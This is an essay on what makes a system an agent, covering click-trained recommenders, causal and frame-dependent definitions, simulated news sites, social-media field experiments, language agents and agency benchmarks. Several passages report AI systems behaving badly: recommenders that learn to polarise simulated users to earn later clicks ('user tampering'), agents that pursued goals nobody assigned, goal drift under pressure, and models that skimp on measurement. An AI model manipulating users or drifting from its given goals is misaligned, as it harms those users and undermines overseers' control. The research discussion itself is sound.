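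One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it adjusts the estimate to reduce this error:

error = reward + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 1, the system has already learned that the recommendation after B earns 0.9 on average, and its estimate for B itself is still 0.5. If she clicks on B, the error is 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. If she doesn't, it is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both errors are positive, so the estimate rises until it reaches 1.4, where positive and negative errors balance. The system now ranks B higher, although the calculation includes no term for her tastes.

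When γ is 0, the same method produces the next-click system. B becomes the better choice when γ is greater than 1/3, because 0.5 + 0.9γ then exceeds 0.6 + 0.6γ. The woman may be delighted that she discovered baking, but the arithmetic would be the same if B were a video promoting a conspiracy theory.

### The causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

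The system must have a way to find out about the change. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse on ice can head left or right. It ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would do better to head left, and after enough attempts it could learn to do so. Changing the ice for only one attempt without warning wouldn't test whether the mouse adapts, because it couldn't know that the ice had changed.

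We can apply the definition to both recommenders by changing one thing about the example at a time and letting each system relearn from new clicks.

| Change | Next-click system | Long-run system |
|---|---|---|
| None | Picks A | Picks B |
| B's own chance of a click rises to 0.7 | Switches to B | Stays with B |
| B's own chance of a click falls to 0.1 | Stays with A | Switches to A |
| B no longer changes her tastes | Stays with A | Switches to A |

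Each system adapts to some change in how likely the user is to click on an item when she sees it, so both can count as agents. But only the long-run system adapts when B stops changing her tastes, because B is then worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks, fewer than A's 1.2. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on which effect we vary.

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to distinguish goal-directed influence from incidental influence. By that test, only the long-run system aims to change the user's tastes, though the next-click system may change them too. The long-run system aims at this only as a means to clicks. If her tastes stopped affecting her clicks, it would no longer adapt to B's effect on her tastes.

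It can be hard to tell which effects a system will adapt to. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of her actual clicks, so that changing her would not increase its reward. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from records of how people reacted to past recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations. So the recommender would still adapt to its influence on people through the model.

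All this assumes that the systems keep learning. Once engineers freeze a policy, it keeps recommending B even if B no longer gets anyone interested in baking. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy. They treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat won't adapt if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

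On the causal definition, a single *E. coli* cell is like a frozen recommender, and the agent seems to be the cell together with its evolutionary history. If tumbles carried the cell forward and runs only turned it round, it would still tumble less when conditions improved, and it would go hungry. Natural selection might correct this over many generations. Anyone who thinks that the swimming cell acts will conclude that the definition picks out the processes that fit behaviour to its effects, rather than agents. Kenton and colleagues would accept part of this, since they hold that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

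### Minimal agency from reinforcement learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents of a minimal kind, while those trained by supervised learning are not.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings through an internal state that indicates that feature. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good meets this condition. AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs, also meets it, because some of its internal states indicate pandas and cause it to output "panda". Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal, so he adds that an agent must also be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to later success.

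AlexNet fails this condition because its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. Even if they did, it would still fail, because its training only compares each label with the correct one for that photograph. The long-run recommender passes because Q-learning credits B with the click that follows it. The next-click system also affects its later inputs, but its learning doesn't take this into account, so by Butlin's reasoning it is no more an agent than AlexNet. The causal definition, however, counts the next-click system as an agent because it adapts to immediate clicks.

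Butlin also recognises a more demanding kind of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly requires any agent, natural or artificial, to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Our Q-learning recommender stores values of 1.4 for B and 1.2 for A but has no representation of a woman who takes up baking, so it would probably fail this more demanding test, although it would pass Butlin's minimal one.

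One objection to Butlin is that a system's behaviour can bring later rewards even if the system wasn't trained to pursue them. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating loses the player half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Q-learning with γ set to 0 maximises only the present reward, so it should never cooperate. Yet in three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. When a program that rarely changes its behaviour cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with a high reward, and the program attributed the benefit of its previous action to its present one.

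Its cooperation persisted because cooperating led to better results later, but only through a confusion between two rounds. Butlin could reply that this is the wrong kind of connection, and he would then need to explain what the right kind is, as causal theorists do with the climber whose nervousness makes him loosen his grip.

Enactivists would object for a different reason: clicks matter only to the firm. Butlin sets biological accounts of agency aside and holds that a history of learning can give a system standards of its own. The same disagreement arises over whether training gives a chatbot norms.

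### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no single answer to whether a system is an agent. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

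The long-run recommender illustrates all of them.

- **Boundary.** We can draw it around the frozen policy or include the training process.
- **Source of action.** The causal test depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues admit this about their own method. If we left clicks out of the model, the method would report that changing tastes was the system's ultimate goal.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. One could even credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° with the goal of keeping it at 20°. We need a further principle to rule out trivial goals, such as Dennett's requirement that ascribing the goal be useful.
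- **Adaptivity.** A frozen policy that recommends bread to bakers and pasta to everyone else varies its output with its input. But it always does the same thing with the same record, so we could also call it fixed.

The claim about boundaries may show less than it appears to. A frozen policy and a training process are different systems, so it is not puzzling that only one of them is an agent. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

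Another objection to those conditions is that whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame chosen, as Abel and colleagues claim. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but physics has a rule for converting one description into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They say they have not defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim, and that it is unclear how to choose a frame. So they give good reasons to state one's assumptions, but they haven't shown that every choice of assumptions is equally good.

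Their argument also works better for recommenders than for organisms. A cell builds its own membrane whether or not anyone draws a boundary around it, which is why Barandiaran and colleagues made self-maintenance part of individuality. A recommender builds no such boundary between itself and the rest of the firm's software.

### Simulated users

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to test whether the way engineers train a recommender affects how much it changes its audience. In the simulation, seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click.

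The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs several recommenders in parallel (here, 20) and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This replacement process can favour a recommender whose audience has become easier to predict, even though no individual recommender looks ahead.

Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests more, and made both their interests and the mix of users shift faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training produced more shift above 60% accuracy and less below it. The simulation assumed that articles change people, so it can't show that real articles do. But it shows that engineers can increase the shift by changing the training method, even if the stated goal stays the same.

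Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users with different politics. In each session, the system made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side.

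With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's politics.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles. The user rarely clicked on them, but they made her more left-wing.
3. For the rest of the session, it mainly showed left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on.

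The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist user mostly what he already liked, since nothing in the simulation could polarise him. It also used the three phases on users it had not been trained on. In the opening phase, the recommender chooses its next observations, and in the middle phase it changes the user who produces later ones.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" when its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change preferences. This is essentially the causal test, applied to the effect on preferences.

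A much cruder system earned a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Polarising people was unnecessary for a good score, yet repeated training kept producing systems that did it. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a reason for concern. But it also suggests that the advantage of polarising people was modest, and a recommender on a real platform, with many more topics and much more varied users, might never learn to do it.

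### Field experiments on social-media feeds

Experiments with real people show that feeds can change attitudes, though the effects are usually small. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* on an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension re-ranked their feeds, moving posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices up for some users and down for others. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer of these posts felt a little over two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

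In a 2026 *Nature* study, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm by randomly assigning nearly 5,000 active users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and shifted some political opinions to the right. For example, it made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. It had no significant effect on which party they identified with.

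Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed.

In another 2025 study, however, Naijia Liu and colleagues found that even recommendations with a heavy political slant barely changed people's views on policy. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The exposure was short, so the experiment could have missed changes that take weeks to build up.

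None of these results shows what a recommender aims at. In Piccardi's experiment, the researchers decided how to re-rank the posts. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer, because X's own algorithm changed whom people followed and therefore what it could later show them. But this could have happened even if the algorithm promoted activists only because their posts attracted immediate clicks. Similarly, if B had a 0.7 chance of a click, the next-click system would recommend it, and the woman would still take up baking.

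In field experiments, researchers change the feed and observe how people respond. To test for aims on the causal definition, they would have to change how people respond and observe whether the recommender, once it has relearned, changes the feed. Researchers can't stop people from changing their minds, but a platform could prevent a recommender from benefiting when they do. Krueger and colleagues tried this in simulations by continually moving each learner to a different environment, so that another learner benefited from the changes it had made. A platform could train one copy of its recommender this way and another in the usual way. Different recommendations from the two copies would be some evidence that the usual one exploits its effects on people. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the method worked well in simple games but not in the simulated news site.

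### The algorithm, the firm and the cognitive assemblage

The causal definition also helps separate the algorithm from the firm that runs it, because we can look for changes that only one of them adapts to. If advertisers stopped paying for clicks, a recommender rewarded for clicks would carry on as before, while the firm would probably give it a new reward. If B stopped interesting people in baking, the recommender would switch to A even if nobody at the firm had noticed what B did. So the firm adapts to what makes money, and the algorithm, while it is still learning, adapts to what gets clicks. Both can be agents, with different goals that usually coincide.

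Kenton and colleagues' method can't distinguish between two agents that have exactly the same goal. If a robot assists a person and both are trying to satisfy her preferences, the method attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. Treating a firm and its recommender as a single agent is less obviously a mistake. Employees choose the reward, collect the data and decide when to retrain, so the recommender could be one of the means by which the firm acts.

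Hayles would draw the boundary more widely, around the cognitive assemblage of recommender, engineers and users. Feedback loops connect them, since each click affects later recommendations and each recommendation may affect the person who clicks. Her idea of distributed agency seems to fit how the woman came to bake bread. The engineers never decided to interest her in baking, the algorithm has no representation of baking, and she didn't set out to take it up.

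But many people can contribute to a result without acting together. Four friends who carry a sofa upstairs act as a group, because each adjusts to the others to get it to the top. Drivers in heavy traffic also adjust to one another, but the resulting jam is nobody's action. A platform and its users are more like the drivers. The woman wants something to cook and the firm wants clicks. If B made her miserable but more likely to click, she would have a reason to leave and the firm would have a reason to keep recommending B.

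An assemblage of people and machines could still be cognitive by Hayles's definition (though Cayley would deny it), because interpreting information in context doesn't require a shared goal. But acting as a single agent seems to require one, at least on the causal definition, by which a system is an agent only if the whole of it would change its behaviour to bring about some result. The firm and the learning algorithm each meet this condition, but the assemblage that also includes the users does not.

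## A language agent that chooses what to read and remember

A recommender affects its later inputs by changing what people click on. A language agent does so more directly, because it chooses much of the text that enters its context window and writes some of it.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why customers in Ireland pay too much postage. The agent writes a short plan, then searches the website's files for the word "postage" and gets forty matches. It reads only lines 200 to 260 of one file and finds that the site charges Ireland the rate for Australia. It records this in a notes file, corrects the rate, places a test order and checks the total. At each step the model only produces text, such as a search command. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context window, and then the model runs again.

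On a long job the window fills up. Many agents then use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the software replaces the old text with the summary. If the summary leaves out the Australian rate, the agent can't use that rate unless it looks it up again in its notes or the original file.

### A prompt that the model explores with code

Compaction works only if the agent can safely forget some details, and it may not know in advance which ones. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that instead keeps the user's whole text outside the context window. The researchers designed it this way because windows are limited (GPT-5's held 272,000 tokens) and because models answer less well as a text gets longer, even when it still fits.

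The system works as follows.

1. The software stores the user's text under a name in a programming session. The model receives only a short description, which includes the text's length, its opening and how to get at the rest.
2. The model writes a small program that examines part of the text, for example by searching for a word or printing a passage.
3. The software runs the program and keeps its results in the session. Only the length and the beginning of whatever the program printed go into the model's window.
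4. The program can also send passages to further copies of a language model, with a question about each. This is the "recursive" part.
5. The model writes more programs until one of them stores a final answer.

Suppose a model has to find out from a thousand documents who founded a certain bakery. It might search for "bakery", find too many matches, and then search for the towns where such a bakery is likely to be. Zhang and colleagues observed a model using its general knowledge to narrow searches in this way.

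They tested the system on four tasks. CodeQA contains questions about large collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers depend on several documents out of a thousand. OOLONG requires the model to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores for GPT-5, out of 100, were as follows.

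| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text outside the window, no further copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text outside the window, with further copies | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5's score of zero on BrowseComp-Plus only shows that the input of 6 to 11 million tokens doesn't fit in its context window. The comparison with compaction is also a little unfair, because Zhang and colleagues used a smaller and cheaper model to write the summaries.

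On three of the four tasks, most of the improvement over GPT-5 alone came from keeping the text outside the context window. On OOLONG, this lowered the score unless the model could call copies of itself. Zhang and colleagues saw the reason in runs with another model, which tried to sort the entries by keywords when it had no copies to read them.

The improvement came from the model's ability to calculate as well as from better choices about what to read. The lists in OOLONG-Pairs fit easily into GPT-5's context window, yet GPT-5 scored almost zero on them. A list of 100 entries has 4,950 pairs, and a program can go through all of them without skipping any.

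The benefit doesn't depend on this particular design either. The BrowseComp-Plus score of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from 0 to 84 when the researchers gave it the documents in a file instead of in the prompt. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) still uses programs to explore the text but doesn't require the model to call copies of itself. Its method aims to improve results by choosing well among several candidate programs.

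### Shaping its own later inputs

A recursive language model chooses what it reads next, since neither the user nor the developers specify which passage to print. It also writes some of its later inputs, because its programs stay in its context window and their results stay in the session, where later programs can use them.

The developers still influence how the model explores the text. They tell it to use code, and Zhang and colleagues found that including an example of how to divide up a task improved the model's first attempt, even when the example was unrelated to the task it was given. They also raised a small model's scores by a median of 28% by training it on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks.

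Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that developers use to make a language model more like an agent: memory, planning, checking its own output, tools and interaction with other models. They compare some of the memory systems to a person's notebook or to-do list. They grant that these additions bring a model closer to interactional asymmetry, the enactive condition that an agent be a source of its interaction with its surroundings.

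A bare model responds to whatever text somebody gives it. The shop's agent starts from one sentence about postage, but after fifty steps most of its context window may consist of text that it wrote or asked for. Two runs that start from the same sentence can read different files and reach quite different results. In the 2009 definition's terms, the agent's state changes some of the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings, much as the diver's muscles end her contact with the cliff.

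Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that such a system acts, because tools and memory don't give it norms of its own.

Even without settling that, we can ask whether the agent writes notes *in order to* read them later. The slime mould's trail also guides it, but the mould leaves slime wherever it crawls. An agent is more selective, since it might record the Australian rate and leave out the thirty-nine irrelevant files. A better test would be to tell the agent that nobody, including itself, will be able to read the notes again. If it stopped writing them, that would be some evidence that it writes them to use later. If it carried on, note-taking might just be a habit from training.

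### Whose goals the agent pursues

The shop owner wanted the right postage, and to work it out the agent acquired further goals, such as finding the file with the rates. One argument against calling it an agent is that these sub-goals have no meaning apart from the aims people set. Finding the file matters only because the owner wants her customers to pay the right amount, so the purpose is hers and the agent is just a complicated means to it.

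Barandiaran and Almendros make a related point about derived intentionality, the kind of meaning a road sign has only because people use it to indicate the bend ahead. They suggest that a language model's output derives its purpose from its training texts, which people wrote for purposes of their own. On this view, when a model writes out a plan and then follows it, the later steps derive their purpose from the plan, whose own purpose was already derived.

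If the argument is only about where goals come from, it excludes too much. An employee who packs parcels for the shop also has sub-goals that come from the owner, such as finding a box of the right size, yet she is plainly acting. A defender can answer that she took on the owner's aims for reasons of her own, such as her wages. Barandiaran and Almendros describe human goals as nested, using themselves as the example. They want to write a sentence correctly in order to make a good contribution to philosophy, which they want because they see themselves as philosophers. The employee's goals also lead back to something she cares about, whereas the agent's lead back to the owner.

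A sniffer dog at an airport does not know why people want to find explosives. It searches because its trainers have rewarded it with a toy, so the search means something to the dog apart from people's purpose in training it. To be similar, the language agent would need some equivalent of the toy. Reward in training is a candidate. According to Butlin, a history of learning from reward can give a system standards of its own, but nobody rewards the agent while it corrects the postage.

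Evolved drives are the hardest case for the argument, because nobody chooses to get hungry. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that every autonomous system starts with goals its designer gave it, whether that is a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature". A defender could reply that natural selection has no aims, so hunger can belong only to the hungry animal, whereas a programmed goal already belongs to the programmer. But a sheepdog's strong urge to herd is its own, even though breeders deliberately gave it that urge.

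Things can go well or badly for the employee, the sniffer dog and the sheepdog, but nothing comparable seems true of the shop's agent. The argument is stronger if it relies on this difference rather than on the claim about where goals come from. It then becomes the enactive argument about norms, and someone who accepts Dennett's view of goals can reject it for the same reasons.

The argument also assumes that an agent's sub-goals always serve an aim somebody gave it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of AI agents had pursued goals nobody had assigned to them. Those goals aren't necessarily the agents' own, since a faulty program also does things nobody asked for. But it is harder to say whose aims give those goals their meaning.

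### How fully a model uses its abilities

Whoever set a goal, we can ask how consistently a model pursues it. A poor result alone doesn't tell us, because the model may have lacked the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

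Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, so even a model with modest abilities can score 1. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, which were between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Suppose towers of randomly picked blocks average 15 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm by measuring as well as it can, but actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

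To find the middle figure, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, a model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Fewer measurements make the average less accurate; averaging four halves the typical error. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't.

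In one task, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used their abilities almost fully, so the models did not simply lose track in longer tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could have done.

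These models are now old, and they had no memory or tools apart from the actions for handling blocks. A more basic problem is that a system can score well without being an agent. A simple program that measured every block a hundred times and stacked the two tallest would score 1, but there would be little reason to call it an agent. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish tasks promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully, so a model that stopped measuring early might be pursuing a different goal.

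### Simulated years in business

Small mistakes matter more in long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that plans and bakes a cake with 98% accuracy and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a recipe had 50 steps and each independently had a 98% chance of going right, the whole recipe would go right only about 36% of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and keeps track of its goal can do much better.

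Several tests from 2026 examine this by having agents run simulated businesses. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent manages a startup for a year, over hundreds of turns, but its context window holds only the last 20. The agent can keep notes in a separate file. Some clients try to cheat it, and an agent that doesn't write down which ones will repeat costly mistakes after the software has removed the earlier turns.

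In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent sets prices, marketing and budgets for 500 simulated days, using company databases full of unreliable signals. The models tested struggled to combine planning, gathering information and adapting to change. *MerchantBench* (2026) puts agents in charge of an online shop for 365 simulated days and reports 48 runs with eight models. The shop's products and demand change over time, because a long simulation of a static market would test little.

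An agent can run a business badly because it lacks ability or because it loses sight of its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests the second possibility by giving models the goal of maximising profits for an imaginary hedge fund and then putting pressure on them to pursue something else. Most recent models kept to their goal, though the paper finds that pressure from the context can undermine this. How well a model respected the ranking of its instructions, such as a developer's over a user's, did not reliably predict how well it resisted the pressure. The paper also warns that an agent may mistake a means for its main goal, as if the shop's agent kept reorganising the postage files long after it had corrected the rate.

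*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error in one direction, while variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. A kitchen timer that always rings two minutes late has a bias of 2 and no variance. One that is equally likely to ring two minutes early or late has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but someone could compensate only for the first. Across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests, models' errors became less consistent as their reasoning got longer. Allowing more reasoning overall, or combining several attempts, made errors more consistent. These findings are compatible if models reason longest about the problems they are least sure of.

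On Dennett's intentional-stance criterion, unpredictable errors count against agency in a way that consistent ones do not. If an agent consistently does the wrong thing, we may be able to predict its behavior by attributing a different goal to it, but no goal predicts its behavior well if it does something different each time.

Success is also hard to interpret because a system with a different internal objective may behave helpfully as long as doing so serves that objective (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). A year of good profits would show that an agent can run a shop, but not that its goal is profit. To identify its goal, researchers would also need to examine its internal states or change the situation so that pursuing profit and pursuing another goal led to different behaviour.

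### A profile of agency

The results so far suggest that a language agent is strong in some respects and weak in others. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung takes this as a reason not to measure agency on a single scale. He describes five dimensions, and a system can score low or high on each.

**Goal-directedness**, at its lowest level, means that attributing goals to a system helps to predict what it does. At a higher level, the system works out what its actions would lead to and how valuable those results would be. If the shop stopped delivering to Ireland halfway through the job, an agent at this higher level would stop correcting the Irish rate, while one that acted from habit would finish correcting it.

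**Autonomy** means that the system can start acting by itself. A system is more autonomous if it relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designers built in.

**Efficacy** means that the system affects the world without needing somebody else to carry out its suggestions.

**Planning** means making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Even at the lowest level, the system must have learned that some results are useful for getting others.

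**Intentionality** means acting for reasons. According to Dung, a system has intentionality if it can combine its beliefs with different goals, revise those beliefs in light of evidence, and reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them.

Dung says that language models without tools lack autonomy and efficacy, and that bacteria have the first three dimensions of agency in a minimal form. His definitions also suggest where a language agent would fall on these dimensions.

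| Dimension | Chatbot | Language agent | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | At least minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Needs a prompt for each reply | Needs one prompt for a long task | Starts by itself |
| Efficacy | Produces only text | Changes files and websites, often under supervision | Acts on its surroundings directly |
| Planning | Limited | Over many steps | None that it has learned |
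| Intentionality | Doubtful | Doubtful | None |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The language agent therefore has more agency than the chatbot. The language agent and the bacterium can't be ranked overall, because the agent plans better and the bacterium is more autonomous.

Dung's profile is more informative than a single verdict, but it makes it easy for a system to count as an agent. Dung argues that every other dimension presupposes some goal-directedness, so a system fails to be an agent only if attributing goals to it is useless. Chess programs and chatbots therefore count as agents. Someone who thinks that a chess program never really does anything will see the profile as a list of abilities, and will still want to know which of them make a system an agent.

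### A threshold for agency

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil prefer a threshold for agency, because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. She can't predict exactly what the cat will do, but she knows what to expect from cats and from this one.

On their account, three factors always influence what an agent does:

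- its **accessible history**, or what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its **adaptive repertoire**, the ways in which it can act, which can grow with experience
- its **environment**

The agent's actions change all three in turn. The agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try the stone on objects it has never seen another monkey open.

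They explicitly don't require an agent to be alive or conscious, but their threshold excludes single-celled organisms, whose responses seem to depend on the kind of organism they are and not on their individual experience. *E. coli* records the past few seconds in its methyl groups but soon overwrites the record. So the bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues use as a model agent doesn't meet this threshold.

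Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the threshold to two systems from 2023. One of them, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to plan and run chemical experiments. It could search the web, read manuals, run programs and control real laboratory equipment, but it couldn't add to these abilities, and it started afresh after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that Coscientist was more like a tool than an agent.

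The second system consisted of simulated characters in a small town, each controlled by a language model. The software stored what each character did and saw, retrieved the memories relevant to its situation, and had the model draw general conclusions from them, such as that the character liked music. When the researchers told one character to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more. Characters who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters meet the threshold within their simulation. However, the researchers who made the characters compared them to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency.

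A recursive language model fails the test for much the same reason as Coscientist. Its repertoire is more flexible because it can write new programs as it works, but each session is used to answer only one question.

The shop's agent could do better if it kept its notes from one job to the next and saved useful programs. While correcting the Irish rate, it might notice that the postal service changes its prices every January and add a yearly check to its list. It would have formed this new goal while pursuing an old one, based on its own experience of the shop. It would then seem to meet all the conditions while working in a real environment.

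One difficulty is that anyone with access can edit the file that holds the agent's history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want an agent's behaviour to be authentic, which they explain partly as not being the product of outside manipulation. If the owner deleted a note or added a false one, the agent would act on the altered file as readily as on one it had written itself. They could answer that interference matters only when it happens, since people are agents even though others can mislead them. They would still have to say how much of an agent's history other people could write before that history stopped being the agent's own.

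### Whether a computer can pick out what matters

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024) that no addition of this kind could give a machine the agency that organisms have. They hold that agency depends on picking out what is relevant in an open world, and that no computation can fully capture how organisms do this.

1. An algorithm works only on a well-defined problem, in which someone has already settled what the symbols stand for and which facts count.
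2. Organisms live in what Jaeger and colleagues call a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and any number of things might matter.
3. Before an organism can apply rules to a situation, it has to turn it into a well-defined problem by picking out what is relevant.
4. An algorithm for doing this would need a well-defined problem of its own, in which someone had already picked out what was relevant.
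5. So picking out what is relevant cannot be computation all the way down.

For example, a cook who smells smoke has to work out whether to check the toaster, close the window or leave the house. The colour of the curtains doesn't matter, but their distance from the hob may matter a great deal. A list of relevant facts drawn up in advance would leave something out, and a rule for extending the list would have the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues think that organisms, including bacteria, avoid this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them before any rule applies.

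The fourth step is the key premise, and it depends on what "well-defined" means. A language model has a well-defined problem, which is to calculate the probability of the next token. But that problem doesn't specify which of a shop's files are relevant to a complaint about postage. The model picks those out by calculation, although nobody gave it a rule for relevance. So an algorithm can have a fixed problem at one level without anyone having settled what is relevant at every other level.

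Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the model has absorbed judgements of relevance from people, who wrote its training texts about what mattered to them. That may well be true, but machines that have to get their sense of relevance from organisms might still be able to compute what is relevant once they have it. Organisms inherit a good deal too. An *E. coli* cell doesn't choose the receptors that determine which chemicals can matter to it.

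The conclusion also concerns only whether an algorithm can capture the process *completely*. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers use tools that find many endless loops. Similarly, a machine might pick out what is relevant in most situations even if no algorithm could do so in all of them.

The performance of language agents is limited evidence about whether a machine can work out what is relevant in an open world. A recursive language model finds a few useful passages among millions of tokens, but the user's question defines what counts as useful. Dou and colleagues point out that an agent's objective determines what information it needs within a single task. The simulated businesses are more open, but their designers still decided which products, clients and events could exist. An agent could therefore run one well and still be unable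 to cope with an open world. If it fails, a later model may succeed, so the failure wouldn't show that relevance is beyond computation.

Work that continues across many tasks would be a better test. Dou and colleagues argue that in such work, no single objective fully determines what the agent should notice. A website that rejects one order may have a temporary fault, but if it rejects several after a redesign, the agent's usual method is probably out of date. When a user corrects one report, the agent has to work out whether she wants the same change in every future report. Designers can prepare an agent for some of these cases, but not all.

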